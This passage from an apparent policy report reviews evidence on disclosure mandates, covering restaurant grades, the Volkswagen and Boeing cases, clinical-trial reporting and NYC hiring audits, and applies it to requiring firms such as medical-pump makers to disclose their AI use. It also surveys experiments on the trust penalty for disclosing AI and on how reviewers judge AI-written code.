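| Estimated effect of grading | −0.28 | 0.02 |

When Ho and colleagues made only the correction, keeping the rest of California as the comparison area and the original list of diseases and years, the estimate for mandatory cards shrank from −0.31 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. It became indistinguishable from zero when they added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original list had left out.

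Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintained that food-related admissions fell in Los Angeles after the grade cards were introduced. They wrote that the fall was clear compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. According to Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Jin and Leslie also accepted that results with the missing term were more trustworthy.

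Handan-Nader and Ho found a spillover implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and reached other counties later. Instead, admissions dropped everywhere at once, continuing a decline that had begun in 1994. When they added just two earlier years to Jin and Leslie's tests, northern California no longer passed as a fair comparison.

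The outbreak explains the data better than a spillover does, so the 20% fall in illness is not good evidence for disclosure. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the illness result had also supported the finding on scores. Jin and Leslie recognised that scores might have risen because inspectors became more lenient, and they used the hospital data to address that possibility. Without that data, leniency remains a possible explanation for the higher scores.

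Later evidence from the same county gives it some support. Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, examined about 140,000 inspections from 2014 to 2016. For eleven kinds of violation, an inspector can deduct either two or four points, depending on severity. Restaurants were 28% to 40% more likely to receive the smaller deduction when it would give them a higher letter grade. Makofske estimated that inspectors had manipulated as many as 5,921 scores, 4.2% of the total, to improve a grade.

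In 2017 the county added a three-point penalty for restaurants with more than one four-point violation. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, found that where the new penalty put a letter grade at stake, inspectors became 46% more likely to record the milder version of a violation. The inspectors who did this most were generally the stricter ones, who may have thought the penalty was out of proportion. An assessor who knows that writing "major AI use" on a form will delay a project by six months could similarly understate the use.

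### How firms and hospitals gamed other measures

Reporting thresholds give firms another way to improve their figures. US factories have to report releases of listed chemicals only if they handle more than a set quantity, so a plant that cuts its use to just below the threshold drops out of the data, and its remaining releases appear to have fallen to zero. Bennear examined this problem in a separate 2008 study. According to the Regulatory Review essay, toxic-release reporting led some large companies to promise cuts of up to 90% before the first reports came out, but totals that leave out plants below the threshold can't show how much pollution fell.

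Firms could also evade an AI disclosure mandate that has a threshold. If a rule required disclosure only when a model wrote more than 20% of a software module, a pump maker could move the AI-written dose check into a larger module and stay under the limit. An overseer who counted disclosures would then wrongly conclude that AI use was falling.

Public report cards on heart surgery had a worse side effect because it harmed patients. A hospital's results depend partly on how sick its patients are, so it can improve its record by operating on healthier people. According to Ho and colleagues, Dranove and colleagues (2003) concluded that the cards reduced social welfare because of this kind of selection. If regulators published fault rates for AI-assisted code, firms could similarly use models only for easy routines, and the published figures would make AI look safer than it would be on hard ones.

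Disclosures are easier to game when the people they will embarrass also produce the data. US airlines must disclose what share of their flights arrive more than 15 minutes late. Makofske describes research on flights that were on course to arrive right around that limit. Airlines that recorded arrival times by hand were 20% to 120% more likely than those that recorded them automatically to show such flights arriving earlier than expected, which suggests misreporting. For AI use, the equivalent choice is between an engineer's statement and an automatic log.

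Agencies could find some of these problems by testing a rule before issuing it, but they seldom test even whether people understand a disclosure. In *How Effective Are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?*, Fraas and Lutter (2016) examined major US regulations issued between 2008 and 2013, along with four agencies' reviews of their existing rules, and found that the agencies infrequently based disclosure mandates on controlled studies of comprehension. An agency could run such a study cheaply for AI use. It could give reviewers two versions of the same pump submission, one of which disclosed that an agent had written both the code and the tests, and count how many reviewers of each version asked for independent tests.

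### What separated effect from no effect

Four features recur in the cases where firms responded: a standard measure, a reader who can hurt the firm, data from someone other than the firm, and a disclosure that is hard to miss. The table compares the cases with a typical AI-use statement, such as one a pump maker might send to FDA.

| Disclosure | Standard measure | Reader who can hurt the firm | Data from someone else | Salience | Result |
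|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water reports | Yes, legal limits | Weak, customers can complain but not switch | No, suppliers take the samples | Medium, an annual report | About a third fewer health violations |
| Mine records | Yes, citations and penalties | Yes, investors | Yes, inspectors | High for investors | About 11% fewer citations, 11–13% fewer injuries |
| OSHA press releases | Yes, a fine of $40,000 | Yes, workers and the local public | Yes, inspectors | High, local news | Better compliance and fewer injuries elsewhere |
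| Restaurant grades | Yes, a score and letter | Yes, diners | Yes, but some inspectors bend scores | High, a card in the window | Higher scores, no reliable fall in illness |
| AI-use statement | No | Yes, the overseer can refuse approval | Usually no | Depends on the form | Unknown |

The four features do not reliably predict results. Restaurant grades had all four, but the evidence that they improved health did not hold up. Water suppliers improved their records even though their customers had little power over them. With so few cases, any pattern is tentative, but a powerful reader and a prominent disclosure may push firms to improve the published figure, while the quality of the measure and the independence of the data may determine whether the improvement is real.

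The evidence that salience matters is fairly direct, because some experiments changed only where people saw existing information. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to show San Francisco's hygiene scores on restaurant pages. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores, compared with those with higher scores. A warning message for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and warned restaurants were less likely to receive a second warning.

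An AI-use statement already has the most powerful reader of any case in the table, and its salience depends mostly on good form design. The two missing features are harder to supply. AI use has no agreed unit comparable to a contaminant limit or a citation, and the facts usually come only from the firm. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that a mandate to disclose information nobody can verify is useless, because readers can't know whether it is accurate. On this view, a provenance record (made during the work to show which tool, version and person produced which part) would matter more than a better-worded declaration.

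An AI-use statement also differs from all these disclosures in what it reports. A citation or a contaminated sample is evidence that something went wrong, whereas AI use might make a dose check better or worse. If a regulator published only how much AI each firm used, firms could most easily look better by using less, even where a model catches faults that engineers miss. Publishing how many AI-written functions had tests from an independent source would be closer to the mine and water rules, because firms could improve the figure by doing better work.

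### From a public audience to an expert overseer

None of these studies measured private disclosure to a certifier or assessor. In the water and mining cases, the regulator already had the violation data before the rule began, so the estimates cover only the added effect of making the data public. They don't show the effect of reporting to the regulator in the first place, which may have been large or small.

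Water suppliers already reported the same facts to an overseer, yet some improved once customers received them too. Reporting to the overseer had evidently not made these firms as careful as they could be. This may be because an inspector who sees hundreds of files each year puts less pressure on any one firm than a local newspaper does. An AI disclosure that reaches only a busy assessor might therefore have a smaller effect than these studies found, unless the assessor has a set procedure for acting on it.

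Loewenstein and colleagues describe a US rule that makes employers tell workers about hazardous chemicals. The rule appears to change employers' decisions more than workers' decisions, and to have more effect where a union can interpret the complex information and act on it. A certifier could do the same with disclosures of AI use. If Baker and colleagues are right that water suppliers improved by learning from their own reports, a firm might learn as much from preparing a private report as a public one. For example, a pump maker that had to list which tests came from an AI agent might notice that every test of the dose check did.

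Sample size limits what anyone could learn by copying these methods. Baker and colleagues had nearly 47,000 suppliers, with health-related violations in 6.9% of supplier-years. Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions were too erratic for their planned Seattle trial to detect even a 20% cut from grading. There are far fewer pump makers than restaurants, and fatal software faults are far rarer than food poisoning. A study of AI disclosure would need a frequent outcome, such as the number of faults an independent assessor finds before release. It would also have to allow for the assessor searching harder when AI use is disclosed, just as inspectors' habits affect hygiene scores.

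Regulators could make such a study possible by applying an AI disclosure mandate to one integrity level or product type a year before the others, and collecting the same assessment results from both groups. The water law's size limits and OSHA's $40,000 threshold gave researchers their comparison groups by accident. A voluntary pilot would be much less useful, because the firms that signed up would probably be the ones that already checked their AI-written code carefully.

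## Case records: disclosures owed to regulators

Unlike the water and mine reports, an AI-use disclosure would usually go to a regulator and contain facts that only the firm knows. Volkswagen and Boeing both owed such disclosures to expert agencies that could refuse approval, and both left out something important. Two other US rules, on clinical trials and hiring software, are useful because outsiders have counted how many people complied.

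### Volkswagen's emissions software

A car maker cannot sell a new model in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it meets emission limits. The application must list and justify every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part of the design, including software, that changes how the emission controls work in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Some of these devices are legal, such as software that briefly weakens the controls to protect the engine. A device that weakens them in normal driving without an accepted reason is a defeat device, and EPA cannot certify a car that has one.

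Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard on the road. Volkswagen left the software out of its certification applications. Listing it would have meant losing the certificate, so in the earlier model's terms the cost of disclosure d was as large as the whole gain b, and the duty to list worked like a ban.

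EPA could check the list only indirectly, by testing cars in a laboratory on a fixed driving cycle. The software could recognise that cycle, and Volkswagen sold the cars for seven model years. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure emissions in ordinary driving. Their grant was less than $100,000, and the council had expected American diesels to be clean. The results raised questions that led regulators to investigate, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release from California's air regulator, CARB. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates the university's analysis to 2014 and notes that it found high emissions in cars with each of the company's two exhaust-cleaning technologies, which made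 a single faulty part an unlikely explanation.

Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year before admitting to the software in September 2015, after the regulators had made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a proper answer. In early November EPA accused the company of also using defeat devices in certain 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2014 to 2016. On 19 November, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015), Volkswagen and Audi officials told the agency that the problem extended to all their 3.0-litre diesels. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

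EPA also told manufacturers in September 2015 that it would add evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). An overseer of AI use has no instrument as direct as an exhaust sensor. The nearest substitute may be an assessor who picks a few functions in the code without warning and asks the responsible engineer to explain them. This would expose code that nobody at the firm understood, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A firm can prepare for a questionnaire that never changes, just as manufacturers could prepare for the fixed driving cycle.

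### Boeing's flight-control software

The Boeing 737 MAX was an older airliner updated with larger engines, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far at each activation, based on a single sensor. A faulty sensor could therefore force the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

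Boeing had to describe the design to the FAA, where one group judges whether a plane is airworthy and another decides how much training pilots need to move to it from an older version. In January 2021 Boeing signed an agreement with the US Justice Department to resolve a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. In the accompanying statement of facts, Boeing accepted that some of its employees had told the airworthiness group that MCAS now worked at low speed, but that two of its technical pilots had not told the training group. The training group removed MCAS from its report on pilot training, and US airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too.

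Disclosure would have been expensive for Boeing if it had led the FAA to require simulator training, because airlines would have had less reason to choose the MAX and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane in that event. The FAA's training group could easily have checked by asking colleagues at the agency who already had the newer description.

Earlier statements to the FAA had matched the original design but had also gone out of date. In November 2016 one of the two pilots noticed the low-speed behaviour in a simulator and wrote to a colleague about having unknowingly misled regulators. According to the agreement, neither pilot then corrected the statements. Prosecutors charged only the pilot who had written the message. The defence argued that Boeing's engineers had not passed on the change, and a jury acquitted the pilot in 2022. It remains disputed whether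 the pilot deceived the FAA or was also poorly informed.

The 2020 US House investigation blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), was written by the Democratic majority's staff. It found that Boeing "withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers, and 737 MAX pilots" (quoted in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation" among the causes. The latter refers to Boeing employees who carried out some of the FAA's checks on its behalf, so the people best placed to notice an omission worked for the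 company that had made it. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge at the Justice Department's request.

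An AI-use statement could go out of date in the same way. A pump maker might tell FDA at the start of a project that engineers use a coding agent only to write comments, and six months later let the agent draft the dose check. A disclosure mandate therefore needs to require companies to update the statement when their use of AI grows, and the update has to reach the right department.

### Late and missing trial results

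ClinicalTrials.gov is a public US registry of medical studies. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of certain drug and device trials to post their results there within a year after the last participant is measured for the main outcome. For ten years people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A detailed rule settled this in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole registry in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them on time (40.9%) and 964 late, and had not reported the other 1,523. The share reported on time had not risen since July 2018. After adjustment for other differences between trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those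 of universities and other non-government bodies, and the sponsors with the most registered trials did far better than those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%.

Outsiders could check this easily because the rule's scope depended on registry entries. Sponsors must make those entries and are legally responsible for their accuracy, so a sponsor whose entries make a trial look overdue is in breach even if the entries are wrong. DeVito and colleagues could therefore write a program that identifies overdue trials. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at their university was still updating its public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, in November 2026.

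Enforcing a disclosure law takes more work than measuring compliance with it. Campaigners petitioned FDA to send more warnings and impose fines. FDA (2024) replied that no software could reliably identify the trials the law covers, so staff had to read non-public documents for each one. DeVito and colleagues had excluded trials whose status depended on confidential information, which works for a statistic but not for an agency that has to prove a case against a particular sponsor. To impose a fine, FDA must also gather evidence and choose witnesses, and the sponsor can ask for a hearing and appeal as far as a federal court. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported that FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but would not commit to fines.

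In the same letter, FDA wrote that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations, which is hard to reconcile with 1,523 missing results. Inspectors probably visit better-organised sponsors than average, and sponsors may fix problems when they expect a visit. Fewer than 5% of the preliminary warnings came from inspections and complaints. A regulator that relied on its inspectors' impressions would have thought compliance was much better than it was.

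DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, and they found no public record of FDA enforcing the rule. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. FDA's own list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, shows no fine against any of the eight recipients. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, which FDA sent in October 2026.

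In the earlier model's terms, the detection probability p was close to 100% but the penalty F was close to zero, so the threat of a penalty gave sponsors almost no reason to report. Nearly two-thirds of trials still had reported results, so sponsors must have had other motives, such as habit, reputation or a belief that the results mattered.

Reporting may have improved. FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to be covered had no results, compared with 36.2% in DeVito and colleagues' data. But the two figures may not be comparable, because the agency did not disclose which years it examined (King & Spalding, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*). On 30 March 2026 FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

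The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think deliberate concealment is the exception. They blame missed deadlines, staff turnover, unclear responsibility and sponsors that no longer exist. Lawyers for sponsors have reason to prefer this explanation, but it fits the finding that experienced sponsors report more often. An AI disclosure mandate would face the same failures. If the engineer who used the agent has left and nobody else had the job of recording its use, an honest pump maker will file an incomplete statement.

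### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to choose among job applicants. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The law therefore permits use on conditions that include disclosure. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

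An independent auditor has to calculate impact ratios, which divide the tool's selection rate for each group by its rate for the group with the highest rate. In US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires only that employers publish the figures.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, searching as a job seeker would and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with published audits by September 2024.

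Nobody can say how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would be covered. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and has no duty to tell anyone what it decided. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, that it has no such tool, or that it judged its tool to be exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

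The published audits looked unusually favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, whereas the city's penalty for not publishing was at most $1,500 per violation per day. On Grossman's argument, job seekers should have assumed the worst of employers that published nothing, but they couldn't tell an employer with a bad audit from one with no tool.

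The city's checks were weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed two years of enforcement and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also received few complaints, partly because many calls to the city's hotline never reached it, including 75% of the comptroller's test calls.

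According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an account by a firm that sells such audits, the department drew its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits. This review therefore scrutinized employers that had published audits and left out those that had published nothing, which is the opposite of what a disclosure mandate needs.

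Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller found that the department was free to look for violations and rarely did. In its reply, the department cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though such evidence would be very hard to find under this law. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but would not set up a way to find violations beyond complaints. It may since have become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities.

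Requiring pump makers to disclose "substantial" AI use would invite the same outcome, because a firm could privately decide that none of its use was substantial. The trial registry is a better example to follow. An overseer could require every firm to answer the same factual questions, such as whether AI drafted any code or tests for the dose check, and then apply its own threshold to the answers. A firm that used no AI would have to say so. That statement might still be false, but a false statement is easier to penalise than an omission that could have several innocent explanations.

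### Known failures and unknown rates

Volkswagen's software was discovered because a research group happened to test cars on the road, and Boeing's omission because two planes crashed. Successful concealment leaves no court record, so we can't tell from these cases how often firms mislead regulators. They may be rare exceptions among thousands of honest applications or the visible part of a common practice. Famous cases also tend to involve great harm and suspected deceit, while a sponsor forgetting a deadline doesn't make the news. The same limit applies to the FDA letter about AI-written procedures, covered in a later section.

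Counts are better evidence, but they measure something narrower. DeVito and colleagues had a nearly complete list of trials, so their 40.9% is a real rate of timely reporting, but they did not examine whether the posted results were accurate. Wright and colleagues could not even calculate a rate of missing audits. Neither study helps estimate how often firms make false statements to their regulators, which is what an overseer would most want to know about AI use.

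These records can therefore help a regulator decide what to require and where to check, but they can't show what share of pump makers would hide AI use. To estimate that share, the regulator would have to pick submissions at random, including those that looked fine, and compare each firm's statement with its development logs and its engineers' accounts. EPA might have caught Volkswagen years earlier if it had road-tested a few randomly chosen cars each year.

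## Controlled experiments: how disclosure changes the people who give and receive it

Court files and compliance counts record what firms told regulators, but they can't show how the same firms would have behaved under a different rule. In an experiment, researchers decide who discloses, so they can compare people who disclose with people who don't. The participants are usually students, clients or software engineers, and seldom regulators. Even so, experiments offer the most direct evidence on whether disclosure makes people more careful, and on the disadvantage of disclosing AI use (d in the earlier model).

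### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when advisers disclose that they profit from misleading the people they advise. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the method in full. The researchers assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates to be advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. For each jar, they read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The adviser had examined the jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30.

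In one group, advisers also earned more when estimators guessed accurately. In the other two, advisers earned more when estimators guessed too high. One of these groups kept the conflict hidden. In the other, estimators saw a note disclosing it in large bold type under each suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
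| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $3 more than they privately believed, and advisers with a disclosed conflict about $7 more. With disclosure, the gap between the adviser's suggestion and the estimator's guess widened by only about $2.50, which could be due to chance and was not enough to offset the $4 increase in suggestions. Estimators' errors were 30% larger with disclosure. Estimators also earned less and their advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

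Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel free to pursue their own interests once they have warned the listener, which psychologists call moral licensing. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments and again found that disclosure can backfire.

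Most people undervalued the coins in the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. The dissertation reports a second experiment that avoided this problem. Its 261 participants estimated or advised on the prices of local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators had better information and kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who profited from high estimates suggested $236,137 on average when they hid the conflict and $255,394 when they disclosed it. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 whether or not they disclosed their incentives. Estimators discounted conflicted advice significantly this time, but disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as before.

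Vague warnings may not help either. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a number that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the number came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. Others read only that its source "may have been trying" to influence them, wording that imitated the finance industry's standard disclaimers. The number swayed the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

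Other researchers have disputed how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experimental results conflict, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the perverse effects. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

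Nobody in these experiments was disclosing AI use, which isn't a conflict of interest, so the results don't transfer directly. But a pump maker wants approval, so it already has a reason to oversell its evidence. An engineer who has written "an AI agent drafted this function" might read the draft less carefully because the FDA reviewer has been warned. A manager who expects the reviewer to distrust AI-written code might overstate how good the human review was. Both would resemble what the advisers did.

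### The loss of trust after disclosing AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the university's account of the work, Ober (2025) reports that in every experiment people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

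Trust fell even when the discloser said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. This is discouraging for conditional permission, since a firm that did and reported every required check might still lose trust. Even people who often used AI trusted disclosers less.

Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector. As in the earlier model, this favours disclosure only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, disclosing would preserve more trust on average only when the chance of exposure was above 50%.

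In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann used written interviews and a replicated experiment with short scenarios to study why disclosing AI use lowers trust. Disclosure made the person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed to the job and less authentic. On this account, trust falls because the way of working departs from what people expect of human work, and it can fall even when the work is just as good. Schilke and Reimann warn that this penalty encourages people to hide their AI use and falls selectively on those who follow disclosure rules.

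Some disclosures may reduce trust less than others. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) examined how the amount of detail in disclosures of AI use in news writing affected readers, and found that not every disclosure lowered trust.

### Engineers rating identical code

When work is hard to check, such as a professor's grading or a designer's logo, observers may fall back on their opinion of the person, but code is easier to judge directly. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python snippet, supposedly written by another engineer with or without AI help. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the researchers preregistered the experiment and also varied the supposed author's gender. The engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower with AI help than without it (6.18 versus 6.80 on an 11-point scale).

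According to LeadDev, the penalty was 6% for male authors and 13% for female authors, and it reached 26% when men who didn't use AI rated women who did. The penalty was also larger for older workers.

The participants worked for a large Chinese technology company where 41% of engineers had adopted AI, according to the summary by Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. They also report that the penalty came from raters who were not AI adopters. These raters marked authors down by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with only 0.02 for adopters.

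Butler and colleagues then looked for the penalty at Microsoft, where almost everyone in their sample used AI to write code. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four snippets by fictional authors. The description of each change stated whether AI had assisted with the code, and a title identified the author as a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label lowered ratings of competence by 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one in the Chinese company. The junior title lowered competence ratings by 0.18 standard deviations for the same code.

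Some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the AI label. Butler and colleagues did not ask each participant whether they had noticed it, although reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on labelled code and only seven of 236 on the rest. The two companies also differ in many ways besides AI use. But AI users in the Chinese company also imposed almost no penalty, so the results agree where they can best be compared. The stigma among colleagues should therefore shrink as more engineers use AI, though Schilke and Reimann's results suggest it may persist outside engineering.

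### Whether reviewers find more faults

Competence ratings matter to the engineers who receive them, but patients need to know whether a disclosure label helps a reviewer find an error such as a missing library entry. Few experiments measured anything that specific.

The most encouraging result comes from *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang et al., 2024), which tracked the eye movements and editing of 28 students as they checked and repaired code from a language model. Participants often failed to recognise that a model had written the code, and those who were told did better at checking and repairing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide that recommends labelling AI-written code where reviewers will see the label, treats the study as strong evidence for this practice but notes that the code fragments were short and the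 setting was a laboratory.

A larger experiment, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found no such benefit. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code changes, some of them incorrect, and varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on acceptance, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. At Microsoft, the AI label did not change the number of comments that reviewers left, but Butler and colleagues did not report whether those comments caught the bugs they had planted in three of the snippets.

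Tang's participants had to find and fix problems, while Singh's only had to accept or reject a change. This might explain the difference, since a warning is more useful to someone who already has to search for faults. The difference could also be due to chance, since one of the studies had only 28 people.

A label can also distract reviewers from the quality of the work. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, gave participants four real security flaws with two patches for each, and asked them to choose the better patch. The researchers then told participants that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them change their minds. In fact, language models had written every patch. Students abandoned their choice 19% of the time when told it came from an AI and 6% when told it came from a human. Some admitted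 to preferring human work without an objective reason. The 14 professionals switched 7% of the time in either case, but with so few people, a real difference could easily go undetected.

Surveys give a more favourable picture of how reviewers would respond. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written changes less, and 61% demanded more evidence before approving them. For human-written changes, 28.5% considered it sufficient evidence to have reasoned through the critical cases themselves, compared with 55.2% for AI-written ones. Fewer accepted test coverage as sufficient for AI-written changes. That would be the right reaction for the pump, because the agent's passing tests didn't cover a missing library entry.

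Respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were likewise less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation, even after the automated tests had passed. The survey's design probably exaggerated the gap, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned extra human explanation. Both surveys also rely on what reviewers say they do. Together with Singh's experiment, they suggest that reviewers may be more suspicious of AI-written code without being better at rejecting bad code.

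### When the reader's job is to check

The coin-jar estimators couldn't pick up the jar, question the adviser or punish a misleading suggestion. An FDA reviewer or an independent assessor has more power, and can ask for new tests instead of guessing how far to discount the firm's assurances. The estimators' failure to correct for bias is therefore weak evidence about overseers who have time to follow up, but overseers without that time would also have to guess.

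Moral licensing is more likely to persist despite the change of audience, because it affects the person disclosing before anyone reads the statement. Loewenstein and colleagues call the opposite reaction, in which disclosers improve their conduct, the "telltale heart effect". The coin-jar advisers had no reason to fear questions about a particular suggestion, whereas an engineer who expects an assessor to ask which tests they wrote themselves has a good reason to write some. Disclosure without follow-up would be closer to the conditions in which the advisers behaved worst.

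The stigma also persists, partly because the engineer usually discloses to colleagues and managers long before a regulator sees anything. A manager who doesn't use AI may think less of the engineer, and women and older engineers may be judged most harshly. Even a neutral regulator could therefore receive incomplete statements. In academic publishing, The Scholarly Kitchen gives researchers' fear that AI use will count against them as the main reason they seldom disclose it. A pump maker could reduce the stigma's effect by automatically recording which functions an agent drafted for every engineer, so that nobody has to volunteer the information, and by keeping the record out of performance reviews.

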